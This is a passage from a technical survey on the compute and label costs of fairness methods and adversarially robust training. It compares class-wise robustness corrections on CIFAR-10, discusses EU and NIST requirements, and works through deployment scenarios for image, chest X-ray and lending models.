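Solving this exactly requires inverting one matrix, which took 0.02 seconds for 757 words and names in a sentiment task. Imposing the full Lipschitz condition on every pair took 422 seconds and gave a worse balance of accuracy and fairness, because it also constrains pairs with little in common. For larger datasets, the program updates the scores a few at a time, which took about 76 minutes for 78,686 biographies on one processor core. The time grows at least as fast as the square of the number of people, but adding a new person takes only one update, with everyone else's score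 held fixed.

The high consistency in the table probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. The test set contained the swapped version of every text, so the graph could link each biography to its own altered copy. A real set of job applicants would not include these copies. A team could create them, but it would then have to run the model on every copy, and the toxic-comment test used 50 for each comment that contained an identity word. SenSeI needs no altered copies after training, so it is better suited to a system that makes many separate decisions.

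### Guarantees of individual fairness

Neither search nor smoothing proves that a model treats all similar people alike. Exact solvers can, but they scale badly. One earlier method took up to 12 hours on several GPUs to train a network with 32 hidden units.

*Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) replaces the solver with interval bounds. The people within fair distance $\delta$ of someone usually form a tilted ellipsoid. The method encloses this ellipsoid in a box with half-width $\delta\sqrt{S_{ii}}$ for feature $i$, where $S$ is the matrix that defines the distance. The interval arithmetic used for robustness certificates then bounds how far the output can move within the box. Even the slowest of the paper's training methods took less than an hour on a laptop for networks with up to 4,096 neurons.

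Training with the interval penalty lowers accuracy. On an income task built from recent census data, removing the protected attribute gave 82.0% accuracy and SenSR gave 78.2%. The basic interval penalty gave 77.1%, and the strictest version, which also covers shifts in the population, gave 72.5%. The average certified limit on how much the output can change between similar people was 0.895 for SenSR, 0.076 for the basic penalty and 0.002 for the strictest version. SenSR's limit is loose, so the actual change may be smaller.

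Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start with a network that a verifier has already proved fair and try to keep it fair during training. The starting networks are easy to verify because they have tiny random weights and do barely better than giving the same answer every time. Verification took between 2.3 and 38.1 minutes per dataset and was needed only once. During training, the program sometimes replaces the protected attribute with a random value, at a rate chosen so that the attribute's effects on the updates cancel on average. Zhang and Sun report that this is much more efficient than certified training, which has to run a verifier throughout.

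The guarantee holds only in expectation and relies on an approximation for small updates. It also covers only changes to the protected attribute itself, with all other features fixed. A network that never receives the attribute satisfies that definition exactly, without extra computation, and can still discriminate through features that correlate with it. The interval method accounts for such features, so its certificates are more meaningful.

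### Worst-group accuracy

Some models fail on a particular group because they rely on a misleading shortcut. A bird classifier may learn that water in the background means a waterbird, for example, and then misclassify waterbirds photographed on land. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains on the worst group's loss instead of the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y) \mid \text{group } g\big].$$

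The program keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, multiplies it by $\exp(\eta L_g)$ after measuring the group's loss $L_g$, and rescales the weights to sum to one. With $\eta = 0.1$, a group whose loss stays 0.8 higher than another's has about 2.2 times the other's weight after ten steps. Because the maximum is over a short list of groups rather than altered inputs, each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

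Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that training to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group fails without strong regularisation, because a large network can fit every training group almost perfectly, which leaves almost no loss to reduce. With a heavier penalty on weights or early stopping, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. But it needs a group label for every training example.

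Last-layer retraining adds little computation to ordinary training. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network normally, freeze everything except its last layer and retrain that layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. This works because the network has usually learned the useful features as well as the misleading ones, but weights them badly. With 1,000 held-out images, retraining mainly takes 1,000 forward passes, while an ordinary training run of 100 epochs on 50,000 images takes the equivalent of 15 million.

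In *Towards Last-Layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reduced the labelling further. They retrain on examples that the network gets wrong, or on which two versions of it disagree, since these include many members of the neglected groups. On four benchmarks, this nearly matched the original method with no group labels for training and under 3% of the held-out class labels, though they still used group labels to choose the settings. For a team with an existing model, this is the least demanding method in this field to try first. However, improving the worst group's accuracy doesn't equalise decision rates or guarantee individual fairness.

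### Scarce attribute labels

A lack of attribute labels is often a bigger problem than computation, because many organisations don't record race or are not allowed to. Adversarial debiasing, regularizers and group DRO all use these labels in training. The adversary may not need many, since earlier research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that an adversary trained on a very small sample can enforce fairness. Random swaps need only a list of words, and graph smoothing can use an annotator's judgements about which people are similar.

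A team needs labels to measure group fairness, whichever method it chooses. If about 20% of decisions are positive, a sample of 200 people from each of two groups estimates the gap between their positive rates with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 12,300 people per group. A team with a few hundred labels therefore could not distinguish a five-point gap from zero, and should probably spend money on labels before spending more on training.

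## Unequal robustness across classes and the cost of correcting it

Adversarial training can create an inequality of its own, even when every class has the same number of training images. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, and measured its accuracy on each class separately. These are some of the results for PGD training, with attacks at 8/255:

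| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Horse | 94.8% | 90.2% | 53.0% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 25.3% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

Ordinary training left a 9.5-point accuracy gap between cars and cats. Adversarial training widened it to 29 points on clean images and left a 48-point gap under attack. On cats, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 23.5 points but raised robust accuracy by only 17.3 points.

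Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network, on SVHN, and with a limit on the total change to the image. It also appeared with randomized smoothing, so training without attacks doesn't avoid it.

### Why the harder class loses more

Xu and colleagues explain the gap with an artificial task. Two classes have opposite means, but one is more spread out:

$$x \sim \begin{cases} \mathcal{N}(\theta,\; K^2\sigma^2 I) & \text{if } y = +1 \\ \mathcal{N}(-\theta,\; \sigma^2 I) & \text{if } y = -1 \end{cases} \qquad \theta = (\eta, \dots, \eta), \quad K > 1.$$

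The best linear classifier adds up the $d$ features and compares the sum with a threshold. For clean data, the best threshold lies closer to the compact class, because few of its members lie far from their mean. An attack moves both classes towards the middle, and many members of the compact class then cross that threshold. Adversarial training therefore moves the threshold towards the spread-out class.

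Suppose $K = 2$, $\sqrt{d}\,\eta/\sigma = 3$ and the budget is half of $\eta$. The error rates are:

| Threshold | Compact class, clean | Spread-out class, clean | Compact class, attacked | Spread-out class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean inputs | 1.3% | 3.0% | 23% | 13% |
| Best for attacked inputs | 0.2% | 6.2% | 8% | 21% |

Moving the threshold lowers the average error under attack from 18% to 15%, but it doubles the clean error of the class that was already harder.

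In this example the easier class gains clean accuracy, whereas in real networks every class loses some. When Xu and colleagues add weak features like those in Tsipras and colleagues' task, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on both classes, and they prove that the spread-out class loses more. The proofs cover only linear classifiers.

Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, attribute the disparity to visual similarity between classes instead. In the internal representation of an ordinary network, cats lie close to dogs, deer and birds and far from cars and trucks. A robust network's errors under attack are mostly among the animals. The two accounts are compatible, since under both, more images of the harder class lie near a boundary.

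### When the gap affects people

Unequal robustness across classes of object can affect people when one of the classes is a person, though a model that recognises cars more reliably than cats is not unfair to anyone. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traffic system that resists attacks on inanimate objects but not on humans. There is some evidence that this could happen. Ahn's *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models* averaged the results of several training methods on CIFAR-100, and "people" was among the least robust of the dataset's 20 groups of classes, with robust accuracy below 13%. That group consists of babies, boys, girls, men and women, so many of the errors may come from confusing one kind of person with another.

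The gap also matters when each class is an individual, as in face identification. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a system might protect some ethnic communities less than others, but they did not test one. A team worried about group fairness under attack should measure it directly. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) does this by reporting separate error rates for white and Black people on attacked census and criminal-justice records.

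### Weights and budgets for each class

Xu and colleagues propose a correction called fair robust learning (FRL). It starts from a finished robust network and continues training. The program repeatedly measures each class's clean error and boundary error on 300 held-out images per class. If a class's error $R_i$ exceeds the average $\bar R$ by more than a tolerance $\tau$, such as 5 points, the program raises the weight of that error in the loss:

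$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i + \alpha\,(R_i - \bar R - \tau).$$

Reweighting alone did not make the weak classes robust enough. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight on the boundary error for deer, that error fell but the clean error for deer rose. Training on deer with a larger perturbation budget avoided that increase, so FRL can also raise a class's budget, up to 16/255. With both reweighting and larger budgets, worst-class robust accuracy rose from 17.3% to 30.5%, and average clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.0%.

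Class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA), published in 2023, does the reverse and gives harder classes smaller budgets. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024), in *FAIR-TAT*, give its rule as

$$\varepsilon_k = (\lambda + r_k)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $r_k$ is the robust accuracy of class $k$ during training. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a budget of 8/255, a class at 70% would train at 9.6/255 and a class at 30% at 6.4/255. Both rules raised worst-class robustness in their tests, perhaps because FRL changes the budgets of a network that is already robust, while CFA changes them from the start. *DAFA* (2024) adjusts both weights and budgets, and found that each helped the worst class on its own.

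CFA also modifies weight averaging, which accounts for part of its benefit. In the experiments by Medi and colleagues, PGD training reached 19.6% robust accuracy on the worst class, plain weight averaging raised that to 21.3%, and CFA raised it to 22.8%.

### Training on the worst mix of classes

Worst-class adversarial training (WAT), also from 2023, minimises the loss on whichever class is performing worst. It closely resembles group DRO, but uses object classes instead of groups of people.

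Putting all the weight on one class can make training unstable, so Zhi and colleagues limit how far the weights may move from equality. Their method, CODAT, finds the most damaging class weights within a distance $\rho$ of equal weights. For $K$ classes with average losses $R_k$, the answer is a formula:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}}\,\big(R_k - \bar R\big)\right).$$

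If two classes have losses of 1 and 2 and $\rho = 0.25$, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Training with these weights is the same as minimising $\bar R + \sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(R)}$, the average loss plus a penalty on the spread between classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes an earlier method that penalises the variance of the class errors directly.

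Zhi and colleagues report that training often fails when $\rho$ is large. This may be because the formula then gives the easiest classes negative weights, which would train the network to misclassify them. Datasets with many classes are also difficult because a batch of 128 images contains on average only 1.3 images of each CIFAR-100 class, too few to estimate that class's loss well.

### Targeted attacks and the confusion matrix

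FAIR-TAT's attack picks a target class for each image and pushes the image towards it, whereas ordinary PGD pushes an image into whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. The targets are most often the classes to which the network wrongly assigns the most images. On CIFAR-10, FAIR-TAT raised worst-class clean accuracy from 67.3% to 73.7%, but worst-class robust accuracy barely changed, from 19.6% to 19.7%. An undefended network scored 13.7% on the robustness test, which shows that the test was weak.

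Jin and colleagues work with the confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of attacked images of class $j$ that the network assigns to class $i$. The diagonal is zero, so each column adds up to the robust error of one class. The largest column sum is therefore the worst-class error, and it satisfies

$$\max_j \sum_i C_{ij} \;\le\; \sqrt{K}\,\|C\|_2,$$

where the spectral norm $\|C\|_2$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. In a million random ten-class matrices, the worst-class error was never more than 1.16 times the norm. Their method adds a penalty that lowers this norm on the training data. The entries of $C$ are counts, which have no useful gradient, so training replaces them with a smooth measure of the same errors. In effect, the penalty gives more weight to particular confusions, such as cats mistaken for dogs, than to whole classes.

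They prefer this to reweighting because the class with the worst robust accuracy in training may not be the worst in testing, and they found that FRL and similar methods increase this mismatch. The mismatch can be large. In Ahn's results, a network trained at 1/255 ended with over 80% robust accuracy on its training images of foxes and 0% on the test images.

### Average and worst-class robustness

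Jin et al. and Zhi et al. each trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared several corrections under AutoAttack. FAAL, from *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), closely resembles CODAT but measures the distance from equal weights differently.

| Method | Average, Jin and colleagues | Worst class, Jin and colleagues | Average, Zhi and colleagues | Worst class, Zhi and colleagues |
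|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.4% | 12.9% | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| TRADES | 49.1% | 20.7% | 49.5% | 24.5% |
| CFA | 50.1% | 26.5% | – | – |
| FRL | – | – | 46.1% | 26.4% |
| WAT | 46.2% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| CODAT | – | – | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| FAAL | 49.1% | 33.7% | – | – |
| Spectral penalty | 49.7% | 34.9% | – | – |

WAT scored almost the same in both studies, which is good evidence that its improvement is real. It lowers average robustness by about three points compared with TRADES, while the spectral penalty doesn't lower it. The order of the best methods is less certain because the PGD baselines in the two studies differ by six points. Each class also has 1,000 test images, so a score near 35% has a margin of error of about three points.

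On CIFAR-100, no method in either comparison classified more than 4% of the worst class correctly under AutoAttack, which is four of the 100 test images in that class. Ahn tested FRL and CFA on the same dataset with a small network and found that each lowered average robust accuracy by about four points in at least one setting, while classifying at most one more image correctly in the worst class.

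Most of these corrections add little computation, because they change the weights, budgets or targets of an attack that the training program already runs. Running PGD-10 on FRL's 3,000 held-out images once per epoch adds about 6% to the unit count.

### Correcting an existing robust model

A team that already has a robust network can correct it by fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues started from a large network trained with TRADES, for which one epoch took 664 seconds, and compared three methods:

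| Fine-tuning | Average, AutoAttack | Worst class, AutoAttack | Epochs | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 23.2% | – | – |
| FRL | 50.0% | 35.4% | 80 | about 15 h |
| FAAL | 52.5% | 35.4% | 2 | 31 min |
| Spectral penalty | 53.5% | 36.3% | 2 | 33 min |
| Spectral penalty, reusing attacks | 53.3% | 36.1% | 2 | 24 min |

Each total is the number of epochs multiplied by the time per epoch. For FRL, this assumes that an epoch takes as long as a TRADES epoch. The last version computes the confusion matrix from the previous epoch's adversarial examples, which cuts the extra time per epoch from 50% to 6%. Since 100 epochs of TRADES training would take about 18 hours, half an hour of fine-tuning adds around 3% to the training time and raises accuracy on the worst class by 13 points.

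The choice of method matters more with a stronger starting model. On a network with 56.2% average robust accuracy, FRL cut the average to 46.5% and raised the worst class by only two points, whereas the spectral penalty cut the average to 54.7% and raised the worst class by 11 points. No correction came close to making the classes equally robust. After fine-tuning with the spectral penalty, the TRADES network still classified 78.5% of attacked images correctly in its best class and 36.3% in its worst.

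### The GF-Score

A team that already attacks a test set can measure the robustness gap between classes with almost no extra work by grouping the results by class. Running PGD-20 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes a little over a third of the computation of one PGD-10 training epoch.

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, avoid attacks altogether. They run images through the network once and give each a score based on its confidence,

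$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\big(p_y - \max_{j \ne y} p_j,\; 0\big),$$

where $p_y$ is the network's confidence in the correct class. They then average the scores within each class. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of 17 robust CIFAR-10 models, and dogs in the other four.

The paper presents $g(x)$ as a certified lower bound on the length of the change needed to alter the prediction. Even if that is right, a class's score is an average, so it guarantees nothing about the class's least robust images. The score also reflects the total change to an image, not the change to each pixel, and relies on generated images resembling real ones.

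The certificate itself is also open to doubt, because the confidences depend on a temperature, a number that divides the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. Changing the temperature doesn't change any predictions, so it can't change the distance to the nearest adversarial example. But with the softmax confidences used for ImageNet, the score of every correctly classified image approaches the maximum of 1.25 as the temperature falls towards zero, even if the image is right beside a decision boundary. The bound therefore can't hold at every temperature, and Shah and colleagues choose theirs based on how well the scores match the models' ranking by clean accuracy.

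The score is more useful as a quick ranking. On CIFAR-10, its order had a correlation of 0.87 with the order under AutoAttack.

Shah and colleagues conclude that more robust models are less equal, because the gap between their best and worst classes is larger. Their figures also support the opposite conclusion if inequality is measured relative to the average, as the Gini coefficient does. That coefficient was 0.11 to 0.14 for the five CIFAR-10 models with the highest scores and 0.19 to 0.33 for the five with the lowest.

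### Whether cheaper training widens the gap

None of these comparisons reports accuracy under attack by class for a network trained with a single-step method. The nearest evidence is a GF-Score for the ImageNet network that Wong and colleagues trained with FGSM, which has an average robust accuracy of 26.2% and a Gini coefficient of 0.39. Two multi-step networks with similar robust accuracy, 29.2% and 25.3%, have coefficients of 0.36 and 0.45. These results show no sign that single-step training adds inequality, but they include only one single-step network and the measure is indirect.

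A larger perturbation budget in training seems to widen the gap between classes. Ahn found that accuracy varied more between classes as this budget grew, with both PGD and TRADES. Jin and colleagues cite a 2022 study with the same result.

Single-step training also risks catastrophic overfitting. Because images with small margins lose their robustness first, the hardest classes would probably fail before average robustness changed much. A team that already runs PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images after each epoch can check for this by sorting the results by class. With ten classes, each has 100 images and a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a class that has lost most of its robustness.

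## Deploying robust models with limited compute or labels

Training uses only part of the resources a robust model needs. A team also has to choose settings, test the model against strong attacks, update it when the data or the attackers change, and run it on its users' hardware. If training takes few resources, these other tasks can take more than training does.

### Testing and tuning

AutoAttack uses much more computation per image than the attack in training. On CIFAR-10, its standard version runs:

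- 100 steps of one PGD variant
- 100 steps of another variant towards each of the nine wrong classes
- 100 steps of the boundary attack towards each of those classes
- up to 5,000 tries with random squares.

An image that survives every attack in AutoAttack takes about 8,800 units of computation, where one unit is a forward pass. AutoAttack stops testing an image once any attack succeeds, so a network with 80% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy needs roughly 45 million units for the 10,000 test images. Training with PGD-10 for 100 epochs takes 115 million units. Single-step training takes 25 million, so one full test can use nearly twice as much computation as single-step training.

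Testing 1,000 images takes a tenth of the computation needed for 10,000 and gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is enough to detect a collapse in accuracy under attack, but not to rank two methods one point apart. The random-squares attack uses over half of the computation, but a team with an unusual defence should still run it, because it can expose a defence that seems robust only because it hides its gradients.

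Testing a new defence also takes skilled work. In its guidance on adversarial machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, advises developers to try to break their own defences and acknowledges that this is often difficult and slow. A team that invents its own defence has to design the attacks too, but a small team that uses plain PGD training benefits from the work of the many groups that have already attacked PGD-trained networks.

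Tuning can take more compute than either training or testing. Mendes and colleagues, for example, used 50,000 GPU hours. A small team can start from published settings, try a few alternatives in short runs, and run AutoAttack only on the best candidates.

### Updating a deployed model

A team may need to update its model when, for example, users switch to new cameras or attackers find a new method. It can usually continue training from its last robust network. Five epochs of PGD-10 on 50,000 images take 5.75 million units, and an AutoAttack test on 1,000 images takes 4.5 million. Four updates a year, each followed by a test, take 41 million units, nearly half of it for testing. That total is a little over a third of the original training run. If attackers switch from small pixel changes to another kind of change, such as cropping, the team needs a new training attack and probably more tuning.

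Language models may need updates indefinitely. In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, making regular updates and planning for quick recovery, and acknowledges that this may be expensive. The proof is about prompts in human language, so it doesn't rule out certificates for image classifiers.

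### The attacker's cost advantage

Meyers's doctoral thesis at Umeå University, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), argues that attackers need far less computing time than defenders. The experiments used support vector machines, an older type of classifier, on synthetic data, network traffic and Twitter accounts. Training time for these models grows with the square of the number of examples, while attack time grows in proportion to the number of inputs attacked. Adding an adversarial copy of every training example doubles the dataset and so roughly quadruples the training time.

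Repeated retraining made two of the three types of model more robust but less accurate on clean inputs, and Meyers could still find strong attacks in milliseconds. An attack's running time correlated only weakly with the errors it caused (0.18, compared with 0.54 for its step size).

These results don't transfer directly to neural networks, whose training time usually grows in proportion to the dataset. The retraining also labelled every adversarial example "malicious", whereas adversarial training keeps the correct label. Attacking one input always takes much less compute than training a model, and robustness depends on whether the attack succeeds. For example, a 100-step PGD attack on one image takes 200 units, less than 1/500,000 of a PGD-10 training run.

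Meyers also proposes an early test for rejecting weak models:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{training time per example}}{\text{expected time until an attack succeeds}}.$$

A score above 1 means the model should be rejected. If training on 50,000 images takes two hours, the training time is 0.144 seconds per image. If attacks succeed after 0.05 seconds on average, the score is 0.144 / 0.05, or about 2.9. Meyers estimates the expected attack time with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live.

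Meyers tested ResNets with 18 to 152 layers on three image datasets, using 100 images for each attack. Meyers concludes that every network failed and that deeper networks were no more robust, but writes in one passage that all the networks met the minimum requirement. The defences included added noise and confidence thresholds, but not adversarial training.

The score would be unfair to adversarial training. Training with PGD-10 requires about 7.7 times as much compute, so attacks would have to take 7.7 times as long to keep the score the same. A network can also score better because it runs slowly, since each attack step then takes longer. The test may help a team discard undefended designs early, but robust accuracy on a few hundred images also takes little compute to measure and is easier to interpret.

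### Small devices and robust distillation

The most robust networks are large, which is a problem on small devices. The weights of the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues take up about 1.5 gigabytes in standard precision, compared with about 44 megabytes for a ResNet-18.

Robust distillation trains a small student network to copy a large robust teacher. In one common form, the student learns to give the same answer on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one:

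$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The program still has to attack the student. With ten attack steps, this takes 23 units per image, plus one forward pass through the teacher. If the teacher needs 33 times as much computation per pass as the student, the total is 56 units, or 2.4 times as much as ordinary PGD-10 training of the student. The team can avoid most of the extra computation by saving the teacher's outputs and reusing them in every epoch, as long as every epoch uses the same versions of the images. Leaving out the attack would save more, but it gave poor robustness in Fu and colleagues' CLIP experiments.

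Quantization shrinks a network by storing its numbers less precisely. Using 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers reduces a ResNet-18 to about 11 megabytes. NIST warns that the rounding errors can grow inside the network and make it less robust, but Meyers reports better robustness on cheap 8-bit GPUs than on the usual 32-bit ones. The effect may depend on the model and the hardware, so a team should test the version it plans to release. Because rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, a naive PGD attack may fail even if the model is vulnerable. Testers can avoid this by treating rounding as the identity in the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues did to break some defences.

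Adversarial training can also run on the devices. Each device generates adversarial examples from its own data, trains locally, and sends its updated weights to a server, which averages them. The attacks add computation but no network traffic. For a ResNet-18, a device still sends and receives about 44 megabytes per round, and the server may have to wait for the slowest device to finish its attack steps. A malicious participant can also send harmful updates, a risk that NIST describes. If privacy rules allow a team to gather the data in one place, central training is simpler and easier to test.

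### What the EU and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and many medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness throughout their lifecycle. Developers must also take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article doesn't set a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy, and it doesn't require adversarial training. It explicitly allows backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and tries to connect their legal terms with machine-learning research.

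The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Small companies may submit simplified technical documentation.

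NIST lists three kinds of defence that have held up against strong attacks: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. It also warns that adversarial training takes a lot of compute, usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs and can make outcomes less fair. Neither text requires a team to choose a robust model over other protections.

### When to limit access or use human review

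A robust model makes more errors on clean inputs, so it is worth having only if attacks are common or especially harmful. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the clean accuracy of the ordinary and robust models, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ their accuracy under attack. If a share $q$ of inputs is attacked, and an error on an attacked input does $c$ times as much harm as another error, the robust model does less harm when

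$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{a_0-a_1}{r_1-r_0}.$$

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network might have 95% clean accuracy and no robustness, while a PGD-trained one has 82.4% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy. If all errors are equally harmful, the PGD-trained network is better only when at least 20% of inputs are attacked. If 1% are attacked, it is better only when errors under attack are at least about 25 times as harmful as other errors.

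Limiting access to a model can make attacks harder without reducing accuracy. NIST reports that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a model whose weights are secret. A limit of 50 queries a day would stretch a 1,000-query attack to 20 days, unless the attacker opened more accounts. The limit wouldn't stop an attacker who prepares adversarial examples on a substitute model, and it can't protect a model whose weights are on the attacker's phone.

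Human review can catch some attacks that adversarial training doesn't cover. NIST describes a commercial phishing page detector that sent uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, rather than gradients. But analysts saw only the uncertain cases, so they would have missed any attack that produced a confident wrong answer. Detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly, so high-stakes decisions need review even when the model's confidence is high.

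### An image classifier on one GPU

Suppose a team has 50,000 labelled images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and one GPU for 24 hours. At the speeds in the FastAT Benchmark, it could train a ResNet-18 as follows:

| Task | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Ten 20-epoch PGD runs to choose settings | 3.9 |
| Three 100-epoch PGD runs with weight averaging | 5.9 |
| AutoAttack on 1,000 validation images for each of the three models | 0.2 |
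| AutoAttack on 10,000 test images for the best model | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **10.8** |

PGD with weight averaging fits easily within the budget, so the team should try it first and has little reason to risk a single-step method. The budget rules out the recipes used to train the most robust networks, which can take weeks on eight GPUs. If the AutoAttack score is much more than four points below the PGD score, the cause may be gradient masking. The team should also check each class separately.

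With images of 224 by 224 pixels, the same PGD run would take about four days, and even N-FGSM would take 26 hours. Fine-tuning a public robust model with PGD for five epochs would take about 4.8 hours. Three such runs and one AutoAttack test on 1,000 images would together take about 18 hours.

If attackers can only send queries and errors do little harm, an ordinary model with a query limit is probably better than this kind of robust model. Human review is also preferable if the team expects attackers to crop or mask images, because the robust model is trained against small pixel changes, which are a different threat.

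### A medical classifier with few labels

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 labelled chest X-rays, 50,000 unlabelled ones, one GPU for a week and 20 hours of a radiologist's time. It sets aside 1,000 labelled scans for testing. At 224 by 224 pixels, 100 epochs of adversarial self-training on the remaining 54,000 scans would take more than the week available. Even with 10,000 of the unlabelled scans, one run would take five of the seven days.

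The hospital should first fine-tune a public robust model for ten epochs on the 4,000 labelled scans and the 10,000 selected scans, using pseudo-labels for the selected ones. That takes about half a day, so the team can compare several runs. N-FGSM with its published settings is a poor choice because it failed on the medical images in PathMNIST.

The radiologist's time is most useful for testing. If 5% of the 1,000 test scans show the disease, the hospital has only 50 positive cases. If the model detects 80% of them, the margin of error on that rate is 11 percentage points. At one minute per scan, the radiologist can check 1,200 more, but choosing them at random would add only about 60 positive cases. Choosing patients whose later records indicate the disease could add several hundred. With 400 positive cases in total, the margin falls to four points.

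The hospital should test for failures by measuring how many positive cases the model detects, with and without attacks, on scans from a hospital that contributed no training data. Only labels from people can reveal a type of disease that the pseudo-labeller consistently missed. The hospital should also compare the model with a classifier that gives every patient the same diagnosis, because even that classifier can have high average accuracy when the disease is rare.

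Randomized smoothing is another option. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet, certifying a day's 200 scans would take about six hours. But the added noise could hide small signs of disease, so the hospital would have to check clean accuracy first. If the model also reads patients' notes, an attacker could change the scan, the notes or both. NIST warns that adversarial training may require too much computation to be practical as the number of these combinations grows.

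An attacker has to alter the scan before it reaches the model. If the hospital controls the path from the scanner to the model, a digital signature added by the scanner can reveal later changes with almost no computation and no loss of accuracy. This is a better first defense than a robust model that misdiagnoses more patients. If the model misses too many positive cases, a radiologist should read every scan. The model could still help set the reading order, although an attack could then delay an urgent case.

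### A lending model with few recorded attributes

Suppose a lender has 100,000 past applications but knows the ethnicity of only 600 applicants, 300 in each of two groups. Models for this kind of data train quickly on a laptop, so labels are the main constraint. If the lender approves about 20% of applicants, 300 people per group give a margin of error of 6.4 percentage points for the gap in approval rates. Reducing it to three points takes about 1,370 people per group, so the lender would need to ask 2,140 more applicants for their ethnicity, which would cost 21,400 euros at 10 euros per response.

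The lender should begin with ordinary boosted trees that don't use ethnicity, and keep all 600 records for testing. Adversarial debiasing and group DRO would use some of these records for training and leave too few to test the result. Separate thresholds for each group are also impractical, because the lender doesn't know most applicants' ethnicity. PGD training defends against small changes to every number in an application, which are not the main threat. If the test shows a clear gap, the lender can collect more records and add a fairness penalty that it computes only on applicants whose ethnicity it knows.

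Approval rates are easier to check than error rates, because the lender never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. With 60 approved applicants per group and a default rate of about 10%, the gap in default rates has a margin of error of 11 percentage points, so a small measured gap doesn't show that the model is fair.

EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity but allows lenders and their suppliers to use it, under strict safeguards, in exceptional cases when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

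Applicants may also change their stated income until the model approves them. Checking income documents and limiting repeat applications address this more directly than robust training does. Human reviewers should check rejected applications close to the threshold and all rejections from groups too small for a reliable test. The lender should also measure the reviewers' approval rates by group, since their decisions can be biased too.
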